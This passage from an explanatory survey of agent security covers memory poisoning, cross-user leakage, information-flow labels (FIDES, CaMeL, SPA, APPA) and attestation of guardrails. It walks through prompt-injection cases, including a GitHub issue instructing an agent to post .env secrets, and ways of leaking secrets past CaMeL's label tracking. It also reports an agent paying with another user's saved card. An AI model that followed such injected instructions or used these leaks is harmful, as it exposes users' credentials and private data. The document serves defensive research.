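An agent's memory can also leak private information. If each user has a private store, a search on one user's behalf can't return another's notes. But companies often pool memories so that one agent can learn from what another has done. In a pooled store, one poisoned note can reach everyone, and one user's notes can leak to another even without an attacker.

Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, put 763 past logins from 99 simulated users into one store. When an agent searched it for help with a task, another user's login came up for 84.7 percent of the apps the task required. Across 54 ways of writing and searching the entries, exposure ranged from 28.9 to 99.6 percent. Only separating the store by user eliminated the exposure.

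Agents seldom used these logins, and did so mainly when memory held only someone else's login, stored as if it belonged to the user. In that deliberately difficult test, seven models used the wrong login in 80 to 94 percent of runs. One agent bought the requested earbuds with another user's saved card, and the purchase passed all nine of the task's automatic tests.

Writing the owner's name into each note reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. A wrong name brought most of the misuse back, so the name has to come from a verified login rather than from the model's reading of the conversation. Even a correct name only influences the model. The secret is still in its context, and an injected instruction could tell the model to reveal it.

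Access rules can prevent that if the software applies them on every route to the data. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a commercial service that marks each memory as visible to one agent, a group or a whole customer organisation. An agent that knew a memory's identifier could fetch it directly, and the service then checked only the agent's organisation. The operator fixed the gap during the study. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) found that another product, AgentMemory, could return one user's memories to another user. According to a later bug report, the shared search function lacked a filter.

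Separate stores are safer for Alder and Birch. A fixed rule can enforce the separation without understanding the notes, as long as each note has the right owner.

### What a signature on a memory proves

Software can protect a stored note in much the same way as a message. *SMSR* (2026) proposes that a trusted server attach a tag to every entry:

tag = HMAC(*K*, content ‖ session ‖ time)

HMAC is a hash computed with a secret key *K*, and ‖ joins items end to end. At retrieval, the software recomputes the tag and discards any entry whose tag doesn't match. Under standard assumptions about HMAC, an attacker without the key has at most a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing a valid tag, so a valid tag shows that the entry went through the server and hasn't been changed since.

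This stops someone who breaks into the database and adds a note. It would not have stopped the poison in MemoryDojo, because the agent's own software wrote it into memory by the normal route, and the server would have tagged it like any other note. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) raises the same objection about a hijacked plugin that has permission to write. Tags also don't expire, and *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) points out that a record still passes the check after its owner has revoked it.

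Someone with access to the database could also delete a valid entry without affecting the tags on the others. Storing a hash of the previous record in each new one makes such gaps detectable. *MutMem* (2026) links signed changes this way and keeps the earlier versions. Omega, a platform for agents in TEEs, also keeps tamper-evident logs.

Summaries are harder to verify. Suppose that Birch signs a message saying that batch 4417 "may" have gone into the leaking pumps, and Alder's agent saves the note "Batch 4417 caused the leaks". Birch's signature can't verify the note because it covers only the original message. Alder's server can tag the note, but the tag doesn't show whether the note follows from the message. A program can't check that by recomputing a hash, because it depends on what the two texts mean. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026)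 reports a study in which stored notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user who had made it.

The software can at least record which sources were in the model's context. Margalit and colleagues traced 50 chains of notes derived from other notes, each four steps deep, and recovered every chain with the correct writers. Such a record shows where a note may have come from, but not which source influenced it.

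A cautious system therefore has to treat every source as a possible cause, which can mean losing many notes. Lin and colleagues report on LinEra, which makes a note unreadable once any source its writer could see has been deleted. Deleting 1 percent of conversation turns erased 73.0 percent of the notes when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8 percent when it summarised four turns at a time, because each note then had fewer possible sources. The score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100 with whole-session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries.

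The same record can limit what a note may do. TMA-NM, another scheme in the survey, ties a note's authority to its verified origin, so a stranger's claim doesn't gain authority when a model summarises it or a trusted tool repeats it. FIDES uses similarly persistent labels. These rules don't require judging the content, but the labels must be correct from the start. Strict rules also exclude useful evidence from unfamiliar sources.

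### Removing poison and rolling back

Provenance also helps after an attack. *memorywire* (2026) planted 30 bad entries of five kinds in a memory store and compared seven ways of cleaning it. Its score rewards removing the poison, keeping the good entries and preventing the poison from coming back, so doing nothing and wiping everything both score zero. Deleting all entries from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best result. Filters that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the false facts sounded plausible. Deletion by source works only if the source labels have survived.

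Letting the agent repair its own memory is less reliable. Chen and colleagues gave every agent the same general request to clean up its memory, without saying which entry was bad. Agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86.3 percent of the cases where it had taken hold, but they did so while keeping all the good memories they were supposed to keep in only 56.1 percent. Success also depended heavily on the agent software. With A-MEM and GPT-5.5, the full repair succeeded in 93 percent of cases under OpenClaw and 24 percent under Hermes.

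Repairs also have to cover everything derived from the bad entry. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deleting the raw entries was not enough and that the summaries made from them needed treatment too. A memory system can also reject the correction itself. Margalit and colleagues saw MemClaw reject contradictory entries as near-duplicates before its contradiction detector could examine them. Such a filter might drop a note that changes batch 4417 to 4471.

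Quarantine takes suspect entries out of use without destroying them, so the owner can reverse a false alarm. Lin and colleagues describe a system, Zep Agent Skills, that quarantines saved procedures. If someone deletes a record that a procedure was based on, the system withdraws the procedure from search until it has been repaired. *MutMem* uses a more lenient approach, leaving suspected passages in memory with a signed warning label.

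Rollback restores the whole memory to an earlier snapshot. Nobody has to find each bad note, but someone must know roughly when the poison arrived, and the agent loses everything it learned after the snapshot. A snapshot can also bring back data that a user has since asked the firm to delete. Lin and colleagues therefore require a restored memory to comply with current deletion and access rules, so if Alder promised on Tuesday to erase Birch's prices, restoring Monday's snapshot must not bring them back. Rollback also doesn't undo anything outside the memory. If the agent has already paid the wrong account or sent out the customer list, Alder has to deal with the bank or the recipient.

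## FIDES: labels that decide where data may flow

Information-flow control can prevent a harmful payment or leak at Alder even when an injected instruction has fooled the model, because ordinary software checks the data's labels before each tool call. FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) applies the method to AI agents. Researchers at Microsoft published the design in 2025, and in May 2026 the company released it as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents.

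### Two rules from the 1970s

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace the method's two basic rules to early work on computer security. Under the confidentiality rule, from a 1973 report by Bell and LaPadula, sensitive data must not reach anyone without permission to receive it, so Alder's customer list would not reach Birch. Under the integrity rule, from a 1977 report by Biba, untrusted data must not influence an action that requires trusted input, so a remark in the shared spreadsheet could not make Alder's agent pay an invoice.

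To apply both rules, software gives each piece of data a pair of labels. In the simplest version, the confidentiality label is public or private and the integrity label is trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from several inputs takes the most restrictive label of each kind:

(public, untrusted) combined with (private, trusted) = (private, untrusted)

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FIDES, also allows finer labels. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. When data is combined, only people on every input's list may read the result. If Alder's managers and engineers may read the repair records, and Alder's engineers and Birch may read the test results, only the engineers may read a report based on both. An integrity label can list everyone who may have written the data, and the label on combined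 data includes everyone on any input's list.

Because a model blends its inputs, FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything in the model's context. Before each tool call, it can apply two checks:

- For a tool with serious consequences, the model must have chosen the tool and its arguments in a trusted context.
- For a tool that sends data out, everyone who can read the channel must have permission to read the data. If *R* is the set of people on the channel and *S* is the set of permitted readers, the call goes ahead only if *R* ⊆ *S*.

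The check on readers doesn't by itself prevent prompt injection. An attacker could still make Alder's agent send Birch a misleading message, as long as the message contained only data that Birch may see.

### The malicious GitHub issue

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates the checks with an agent that sorts bug reports. The reports arrive as "issues" on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and anyone can write one for a public project. The agent can read issues, read and write the project's files, and post public comments.

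An attacker submits a report about a failed build on macOS. Below the error message, the attacker writes that the user has authorised access to the project's secrets. The attacker then instructs the agent to read `.env`, a file developers often use for passwords and keys, and post its contents as a reply. In this example, the model treats both the claim and the instructions as genuine.

| What the agent tries | Decision | Label of the context afterwards |
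|---|---|---|
| Start on the user's request | | Trusted, public |
| Read the issue | Allowed | Untrusted, public |
| Read `.env` | Allowed | Untrusted, private |
| Post the contents as a comment | Blocked, because the context is private and the comment public | Untrusted, private |
| Overwrite a project file instead | Blocked, because the context is untrusted | Untrusted, private |

The file is labeled trusted and private. Reading it makes the context private, but the context stays untrusted because it still contains the issue.

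Early in the post, Microsoft says the comment was blocked because the issue was untrusted, but in the step-by-step account it says the private file was the reason. The difference matters because if the comment tool checks only confidentiality, the attacker can't obtain the passwords but can still make the agent post a false public statement under the project's name.

The developer can also let the user override a block. The software then shows the user the tool and the label that caused the block and waits for a decision, so the protection depends on the user deciding correctly.

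### Hidden variables and a model without tools

After reading the issue, the agent can't edit a file for the rest of the session without an override, even if its user asks for a harmless correction. FIDES can avoid this by storing the untrusted text under a variable name and showing the main model only the name. Microsoft's release does this by default, although the GitHub example turns it off. The original design hides data only when reading it would make the context's label more restrictive.

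The main model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a summary of the latest three emails sent to a colleague on Slack:

1. The main model calls the email tool, and the software stores the emails in a variable.
2. The main model asks a second model to summarise that variable. This "quarantined" model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in an email can't make it send anything. The software stores its summary in another variable and labels it untrusted.
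3. The main model calls the Slack tool with the colleague's name and the summary's variable.

The main model never saw the emails, so its choice of tool and recipient is still trusted. A policy can require this choice to be trusted while allowing the message itself to be untrusted. The emails could still corrupt the summary, for example if they contain an instruction for the quarantined model to leave it empty. The idea of separating the two models comes from a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison.

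In some tasks, the main model's next step depends on what the data contains. For example, it may have to add a meeting to the calendar only if an email requests one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, which the main model then reads. An attacker who controls the emails can influence that answer, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits. FIDES can include the answer's type in the label, so a policy can allow an action to depend on a yes-or-no answer but not on free text.

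Alder could use this for Birch's reply. If Birch shipped 16 batches in March, the quarantined model would have to pick one from that list, which gives an attacker at most 4 bits of influence. The attacker could still make the model pick the wrong batch, but couldn't use its answer to pass along an instruction such as "attach the customer list".

### What the paper proves

Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which means that for a fixed sequence of steps by the agent, changing the secrets in the stored data does not change anything an outsider can see. Formally, let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of the stored data that agree on everything public but may differ in their secrets, and let *g* be the effect of that sequence of steps. Explicit secrecy requires that *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) also agree on everything public.

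The property doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from the agent's choice of steps. If Alder's agent contacts a certain supplier only when a hospital's pump has failed, the supplier can infer the failure from the contact. Timing and network packet sizes can also reveal secrets. A stronger property, noninterference, would also cover the choice of steps, but the researchers consider it too restrictive for FIDES. It would in effect prevent the agent from calling any tool with publicly visible results after calling one that may read secrets.

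The proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, which real models usually don't. The design also assumes that the user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the labels and policies are correct. For example, someone at Alder has to mark the customer list as private, and the proof doesn't cover cases where they forget.

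### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The attacker knows which tools the agent has and plants instructions in the data those tools return. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding data in variables, without checking tool calls, reduced the number to 21. With the checks on, no attack succeeded, even against the ordinary agent.

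AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. The researchers inspected such cases and discounted them because the software had blocked the tool, the policies permitted the action, or the attack had only changed some text. They had also labelled a data field untrusted whenever at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The final count of zero successful attacks therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company labelling its own data can't know which fields future attacks will use.

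The checks made the agents less useful. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

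With the checks on, FIDES completed an average of 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, because hidden variables kept its context trusted for longer. FIDES still failed some tasks because GPT-4o mixed up variable names and made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead grew to 16 points.

A better model can't remove the whole loss, however, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the software, as designed, blocks the payment, even though the user wanted the file to determine it.

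### CaMeL and a machine-checked alternative

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also separates a main model from a quarantined one. The main model writes a complete program from the user's request before any tool runs, whereas FIDES chooses one call at a time. An interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Each tool has its own policy that checks those records. Girrens and Wang note that such policies can express rules a simple label comparison can't, but somebody has to write each one correctly.

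Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 66.7 percent of runs with GPT-5.2 and 70.8 percent with MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 37.5 percent with either model and blocked every attack in the runs that finished. The sample is small, with margins of error above 20 points, but the drop is similar to the ordinary agent's drop in the FIDES tests.

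The researchers also found two ways to get secrets past CaMeL's tracking. One uses a trick that security researchers have known since the 1970s. A program sets a public variable to indicate that a customer is rich, then changes it, through an intermediate variable, only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that would change the variable never runs, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. The program can then send an email that depends on the variable, and the email reveals that the balance is high.

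The other leak occurs through CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the part that tracks labels. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, so each attempt can reveal one bit of the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

To rule out such gaps, Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every operation passes labels on. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including those the model writes while the agent runs. This means that changing the secrets doesn't change the probability of anything a public observer can see, except that it may affect whether the program finishes. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean, and it covers the interpreter that actually runs the agent. The proof still assumes that developers label the data sources correctly and put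 checks on every sensitive tool.

With the label checks on, the test agent, Randori, completed 75 percent of the banking runs using GPT-5.2. Some of these completions depend on a command called "endorse", which marks an untrusted value as trusted. When the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the model can add an endorsement of the file's contents to the plan before the file is opened. Without the command, completion fell from 75 to 62.5 percent with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6 to 54.2 percent with MiMo-v2.5. The proof also shows that endorsing untrusted data can't release secrets.

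Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. Both replaced the contents of a file that the user had told the agent to follow and that the agent had endorsed. The endorsement command lets an auditor see the exception, but it doesn't make the file safe to follow.

### Labels that last from Monday to Tuesday

Labels in FIDES apply within a single run, but poisoned memory can take effect weeks later. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an Acme invoice. The invoice lists the attacker's bank account. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". Even if the agent ignores every injected instruction, it may send the money to that account.

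Their system, SPA, stores each result with its label. When a new request arrives, the main model writes a complete plan using only a description of the saved item, such as "details of the Acme invoice", not its contents. Before any tool runs, software follows the labels through the plan and rejects it if a step breaks a rule. The model gets no second attempt, because repeated rejections could help an attacker find a plan that passes. If the plan retrieves the invoice, the invoice keeps its original label, so an untrusted account number can't reach a payment tool that requires trusted input.

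The same rule would block a genuine Acme invoice, and this kind of conflict was common in the tests. With GPT-5.4-nano, the label checks lowered SPA's completion rate on the ordinary AgentDojo tasks from 53.0 to 29.0 percent. When the researchers split the tasks into several requests, the rate fell from 62.5 to 35.3 percent. With the checks on, the agents still retrieved the right saved item in 89.9 percent of the cases where it existed.

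Label checks improved security only slightly in these tests. They reduced the attack success rate from 0.4 to 0.0 percent in ordinary runs and from 0.3 to 0.2 percent in split runs. Writing the plan before reading any data had already stopped most attacks. Girrens and Wang add that AgentDojo's attacks are a weak test of delayed poisoning, so the results don't show how SPA would handle an attack designed to target memory.

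### Missing labels, stranded agents and tired users

A label system can fail if someone forgets a label, because Microsoft's release treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If Alder connects a new web search tool and nobody labels it, a planted instruction from the web counts as trusted, and the integrity check lets it through. Microsoft is considering making "untrusted" the default. That would be safer, but it would block many harmless actions until developers had labelled their tools.

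*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that adds an "unknown" label. Data from an unlabelled tool can move through the agent's work until a call to a sensitive tool depends on whether that data is trustworthy. The software then assigns a label using a method the company has approved in advance, or blocks the call if there is no such method.

Another objection is that labels only become more restrictive. Once an agent has read something untrusted, its context stays untrusted no matter what else it reads. Microsoft lists this among FIDES's limitations and is considering labels that apply to single messages or expire when the software condenses the context.

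APPA uses a disposable branch, a temporary copy of the agent that starts with the same context and label. Suppose a support agent needs details from a public web page but must later update an internal database. It creates a branch and specifies in advance what the branch may return, such as a ticket number and a severity level from a fixed list. The branch reads the page and returns those values. The software checks their format and discards the branch along with the text it read. A branch can call tools and work through several steps, whereas FIDES's quarantined model has no tools and answers a single prompt.

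The format check doesn't show that the values are true, and an attacker may have made the branch report a minor fault as critical. APPA keeps the returned values untrusted unless the company has explicitly decided to trust them. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo anything it did outside, such as sending an email.

APPA also handles tools that read and send data in one step. One of its test tools fetches a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. Software that checks only the context's label from before the call would allow the email, because the context is still public at that point. APPA calculates the label that the call would produce and blocks the call before the tool reads the ledger.

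Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes with three models, using the 24 security tasks in the public benchmark AgentThreatBench and 20 office scenarios of their own. They left out AgentDojo because current models resist its attacks even without a defence. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes that APPA guarded. With APPA, the models completed between 64.2 and 76.7 percent of the security tasks and between 87 and 91 percent of the office scenarios. Without the branches, completion in the office scenarios fell to 56.5 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna. The 1,320 episodes repeat only 44 tasks, however, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,320 different attacks would be.

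In the office scenarios, two versions of FIDES completed only 36 to 46 percent of episodes, and attacks succeeded in 26 to 35 percent. The researchers set up both versions themselves, and their FIDES policies left out some of the rules that APPA enforced, such as exact recipients and the order of steps. The comparison shows how much the results depend on the policies, and FIDES might do better with equivalent rules. One FIDES version completed more of the memory-poisoning tasks than APPA did with every model.

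Users may also grow tired of approval requests and start accepting them without reading. Costa and colleagues list this as a weakness of defences that rely on human confirmation, but FIDES can turn every blocked call into an approval request. APPA ties each approval to one exact call, so permission to send batch 4417 to Birch can't later cover the customer list. The approval can come from a person, a fixed rule or another model, within limits set in advance. Kravchenko and colleagues didn't measure whether this design reduces fatigue, and approving every call separately could make it worse. They also describe Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that shows the model the labels and policies so it can look for a plan that breaks fewer rules.

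### When labelled data reaches another firm

All these systems assume that one organisation controls the software that checks the labels. Alder can mark its repair records "for Alder and Birch only", but once Birch's agent receives them, the mark's effect depends on Birch's software, which may have no such label, drop it when writing a summary, or ignore it. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) propose placing a checkpoint beside each agent that inspects everything the agent sends. They acknowledge that this gives a company no control over what an outside service does with the data afterwards. Alder's last reliable chance to protect a record is therefore the check before it leaves, and Alder should send only what Birch needs.

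Incoming data has a similar problem, because Birch's agent could label its own reply "trusted", and an attacker who had compromised the agent would do so. Tran and colleagues warn that a sender may hide, drop or fake information the receiver needs for its checks. They suggest that organisations agree on labels in advance and attach them in a form the receiver can verify, but they leave the design to future research.

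Signing the label wouldn't make it accurate. It would be safer for Alder's software to assign its own integrity label to everything from Birch, whatever label came with it. With the finer labels in FIDES, the software could record Birch as a possible writer, and each tool's policy could determine what Birch's data may influence. A policy might then allow Birch's reply to fill a field in a report but not to set the recipient of an email.

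To protect data it sends to Birch, Alder would need evidence that Birch's machines run software that enforces Alder's labels. Remote attestation could supply part of that evidence. Encryption could also keep the data from anyone without a key, whether or not their software enforces the labels.

### False content that every rule permits

Labels record where data came from and where it may go, so they don't help when an approved source is wrong. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to follow a payment file that the attacker had changed. A fixed rule could have stopped the payment only by blocking the agent from acting on any such file, including unaltered ones. Garby and colleagues point out that the same payment case came up in tests of CaMeL, whose designers excluded it from the attacks they meant to stop.

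Confidentiality can depend on meaning too. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) obtained private data from agents without injecting any instructions. In one attack, an outsider shares a page that mixes a man's real medical details with invented ones and asks the agent to delete whatever doesn't match its records. The agent never writes anything private, but by deleting the invented entries it shows the outsider which details are real.

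A strict label rule could prevent this if someone had marked the delete tool as a channel to outsiders. But once the agent had read a private record, the rule would block all its edits to the shared page, including harmless ones. The researchers' own system, FlowSeal, is designed to let harmless edits through. When an agent that has read private records tries to write to someone without permission to see them, fixed code sends the proposed text and the records to a separate model. That model returns only a judgment on whether the text is safe to release, and it isn't given the attacker's conversation with the agent.

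In the live test with Gmail and the note-taking service Notion, the deletion attack leaked 34.7 percent of the private items past an earlier defence and none past FlowSeal. Across all the simulated attacks, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3 percent of items. It completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the best alternative. Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES. They describe it as leaving enforcement to the language model, but in the published design ordinary software makes the decision. FlowSeal, by contrast, relies on a model's judgement at the last step, and its confidentiality proof holds only if that model never mistakes a private text for a safe one.

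Labels can't show that the batch number was transposed either, but they can limit the damage. Alder's software can label the number untrusted and prevent the agent from starting a recall on its own. An engineer then has to decide whether to recall the batch, and can learn from the label only that the number came from Birch.

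## Proof-of-Guardrail: what one attestation proves

The Proof-of-Guardrail system shows, step by step, how remote attestation could give Alder the evidence it needs about Birch's software. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, designed it for people who use an agent that someone else runs. The agent's developer promises to check every reply with a guardrail, software that blocks messages or tool calls that break a safety rule. Users can't see whether the guardrail runs, and the developer doesn't want to show the agent's private instructions to an auditor.

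### From the program to the signature

The developer puts the guardrail inside a public program, *f*, which all of the agent's inputs, tool calls and replies must pass through. The private agent is a secret input, *s*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Load. The developer starts *f* in a TEE, and the platform computes a hash of the program it has loaded. This hash is the measurement, *m*.
2. Add the agent. The program takes in *s*. The platform has already computed *m*, so *m* reveals nothing about the agent.
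3. Run. A user sends a question, *x*, and the program computes the reply *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*).
4. Commit. The program computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), which ties the reply to the question.
5. Sign. The platform puts *m* and *d* into an attestation document and signs it with a key that the developer can't reach.

The user receives the reply and the document, and then makes three checks:

- The signature must trace back to the company behind the platform, such as Amazon or Intel.
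- The measurement must match the one the user expects for the public program.
- The hash of the question sent and the reply received must equal *d*.

The first check shows that a genuine TEE produced the document, unless someone has stolen a signing key, as in the TEE.fail attacks. The second identifies the program. The third shows that this program produced this reply to this question, but only if the second also passes. A modified program could put any hash in the document, but its measurement would be different.

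In the firms' case, *f* could be the software that enforces Alder's labels and *s* could be Birch's private agent. Alder could then check the software without seeing the agent. Each attestation covers one program, so a chain of agents needs links between their attestations. Omega provides these links.

### Old replies and borrowed attestations

Like an ordinary signature, an attestation doesn't show that a reply is new, so the developer can answer a repeated question with an old reply and its attestation document. The risk is greater in the version that Jin and colleagues built for chat, because it leaves *x* out of the hash. The developer could then use an old reply saying "Yes, that is safe" to answer any question.

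The remedy is again a nonce, a one-time number that the verifier sends and the TEE includes in the signed document. With the full version of Proof-of-Guardrail, users could get the same protection by adding a random number to the question.

A nonce doesn't prevent a relay attack. Suppose Alder wants to send private records to a TEE on a dishonest host. The host starts a genuine TEE, forwards Alder's nonce to it and passes the new attestation document back. But Alder's encrypted connection ends in an ordinary program that the host controls. Every check succeeds, so Alder sends its records to that program. Proof-of-Guardrail isn't designed to prevent this, because it assumes the developer may read the questions and replies anyway.

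*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) solves both problems with AEGIS, a router that carries requests from agents to model providers. An ordinary router decrypts each message before forwarding it, so its operator can copy passwords or rewrite commands. A third party that ran a data bridge for Alder and Birch could copy or alter their data in the same way.

In AEGIS, the encrypted connection ends inside the TEE, which holds the connection's private key. The signed document contains the nonce and a hash of the connection's certificate, H(*cert*). The user's software checks that hash against the certificate on the connection it is using. The host can copy the certificate but can't use it without the private key, so the relay fails. The software sends nothing until all the checks pass.

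Xie and colleagues tried four attacks on an ordinary router: rewriting a command, replacing a software package with a malicious lookalike, making such changes only on a chosen trigger, and searching the traffic for secrets. All four worked on that router but failed against AEGIS. For small requests, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, including 2.0 for the TEE and its checks. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds.

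The host can still see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed text from such traces and note that a router's operator is especially well placed to do this. Padding every piece to the same size would hide the sizes, but AEGIS doesn't do that yet.

### Where the expected measurement comes from

A measurement is useful only to someone who knows which program it stands for. Compilers often produce slightly different files from the same source code, for example because they record the time, so the hashes differ. A reproducible build removes these differences, so Alder can download the public source, build the program itself, and compare its measurement with the one in the attestation.

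An operator could still prepare a special release for one victim. AEGIS therefore requires the operator to sign each release and enter it in a public log that allows additions but no changes. The user's software rejects any release missing from the log, and any log that conflicts with the last version it received. Detecting a log that shows different contents to different users requires outside observers who compare their copies.

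Alder would then know exactly which code is running, but that code could still be harmful. As Xie and colleagues put it, "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". If the public source sends a copy of every record to a competitor, the build will still reproduce and the attestation will still be valid.

Somebody therefore has to read the code, and AEGIS makes that easier by keeping billing, account selection and management outside the TEE, leaving 851 lines that handle private text. To test whether AI coding agents could help with the review, the researchers planted ten violations of the router's security rules, one at a time. Codex found eight, Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The ten cases were small, and the 851 lines exclude the operating system and shared tools in the measured image. Xie and colleagues describe the audit as review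 rather than proof.

### The trial with OpenClaw

Jin and colleagues tested Proof-of-Guardrail on OpenClaw agents in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. The agent could reach a language model only through a small server inside the TEE, so the guardrail could inspect everything that passed through. The researchers then tampered with the system in three ways.

| Simulated tampering | Check that failed | Detected |
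|---|---|---|
| Change a line of the guardrail's code | Measurement | 10 of 10 |
| Change a random byte of the document | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| Change the reply | Hash of question and reply | 100 of 100 |

Hashes and signatures should catch every such change, so the perfect scores mainly show that the researchers implemented them correctly. The trial didn't include a replayed document or an attack on the hardware.

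The guardrails and the agent's replies took 25 to 38 percent longer inside a TEE than outside one. On one set of questions, the average reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and verifying one took 5. The TEE server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. The difference is mainly because the whole system has to fit in the TEE's memory.

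The design protects users from a dishonest developer, but users still have to trust Amazon, whose software measures the program and guards the signing key. Amazon is the infrastructure operator, one of the four adversaries Forough and colleagues describe.

### A guardrail that ran and missed

The trial also measured how good the guardrails were. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught 54 percent of the unsafe content (its recall). Of the content it flagged, 59 percent was really unsafe (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

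F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56.

The attestation would have been valid for both the 54 percent that the guardrail caught and the 46 percent it missed. Loki, a tool that checks facts by searching the web, caught 81 percent of the non-factual material but recognised only 61 percent of the factual material as factual. A better guardrail would improve these figures without changing the attestation, which shows only that the chosen guardrail ran.

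Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can privately test misleading replies against it until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that passes its guardrail and presents a valid proof but still gives false advice. They therefore warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

Developers can also choose which genuine results to share. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) point out in *VET Your Agent* that proving each output authentic doesn't stop a host from withholding some. If Birch's agent gave three different batch numbers in three runs, Birch could send only the one that suited it, with a valid attestation.

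### What stays outside the proof

Some of the things that determine whether a reply is right or private lie beyond the attestation altogether:

- External services. The agent's model, GPT-5.1, ran on outside servers, and so did Llama Guard. The attestation covered the code that called them, but not what they computed. The code can verify that it has reached the genuine service, and users must then decide whether to trust that service.
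- Flaws in the measured program. The private agent enters after the measurement. If a bug lets it run commands inside the TEE, it could bypass the guardrail while *m* stays the same. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text prompts from the developer and no executable code.
- Poisoned weights. If a model runs inside the TEE, a hash can identify its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The hash doesn't show whether someone planted a hidden behaviour in the training data.
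- False inputs. A TEE processes batch 4417 as faithfully as batch 4471. It also runs an agent that has just read an injected instruction. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, describe the guarantee as "code integrity, not intent integrity".
- Data that has left the TEE. Once the program sends a customer list to an ordinary server, the attestation says nothing about who reads it there.

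Moving the model into a TEE would close part of the first gap, but the model's provider would have to offer this, and users would have to trust the chip maker. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on an Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models, in which this protection reduced throughput by 15.4 percent with one request at a time and by 2.9 percent with 64 at a time.

VET, built by Grigor and colleagues, instead gives each agent an identity document that lists its model and tools and how to verify each one. For a model behind an ordinary web service, VET uses a "Web Proof", in which the agent's host and an independent notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the service. The notary can't read the conversation but signs a commitment to it. If the notary was honest, anyone can later check that a reply came from, say, Anthropic's server.

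In VET's tests, notarising the conversation made the first message 16 to 77 percent slower. By the 32nd message, each exchange took about two to eight times as long as a direct one, because there was more conversation to notarise. A Web Proof doesn't show which model the server ran. VET also has no protection against replay, so a host can present an old proof as new.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of model execution

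A cryptographic proof can show what a model computed without relying on protected hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights. For each reply, it produces a proof that a model with those weights, given the prompt, outputs that reply. A verifier can check the proof without the weights and without running the model. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the hidden data except that the statement being proved is true.

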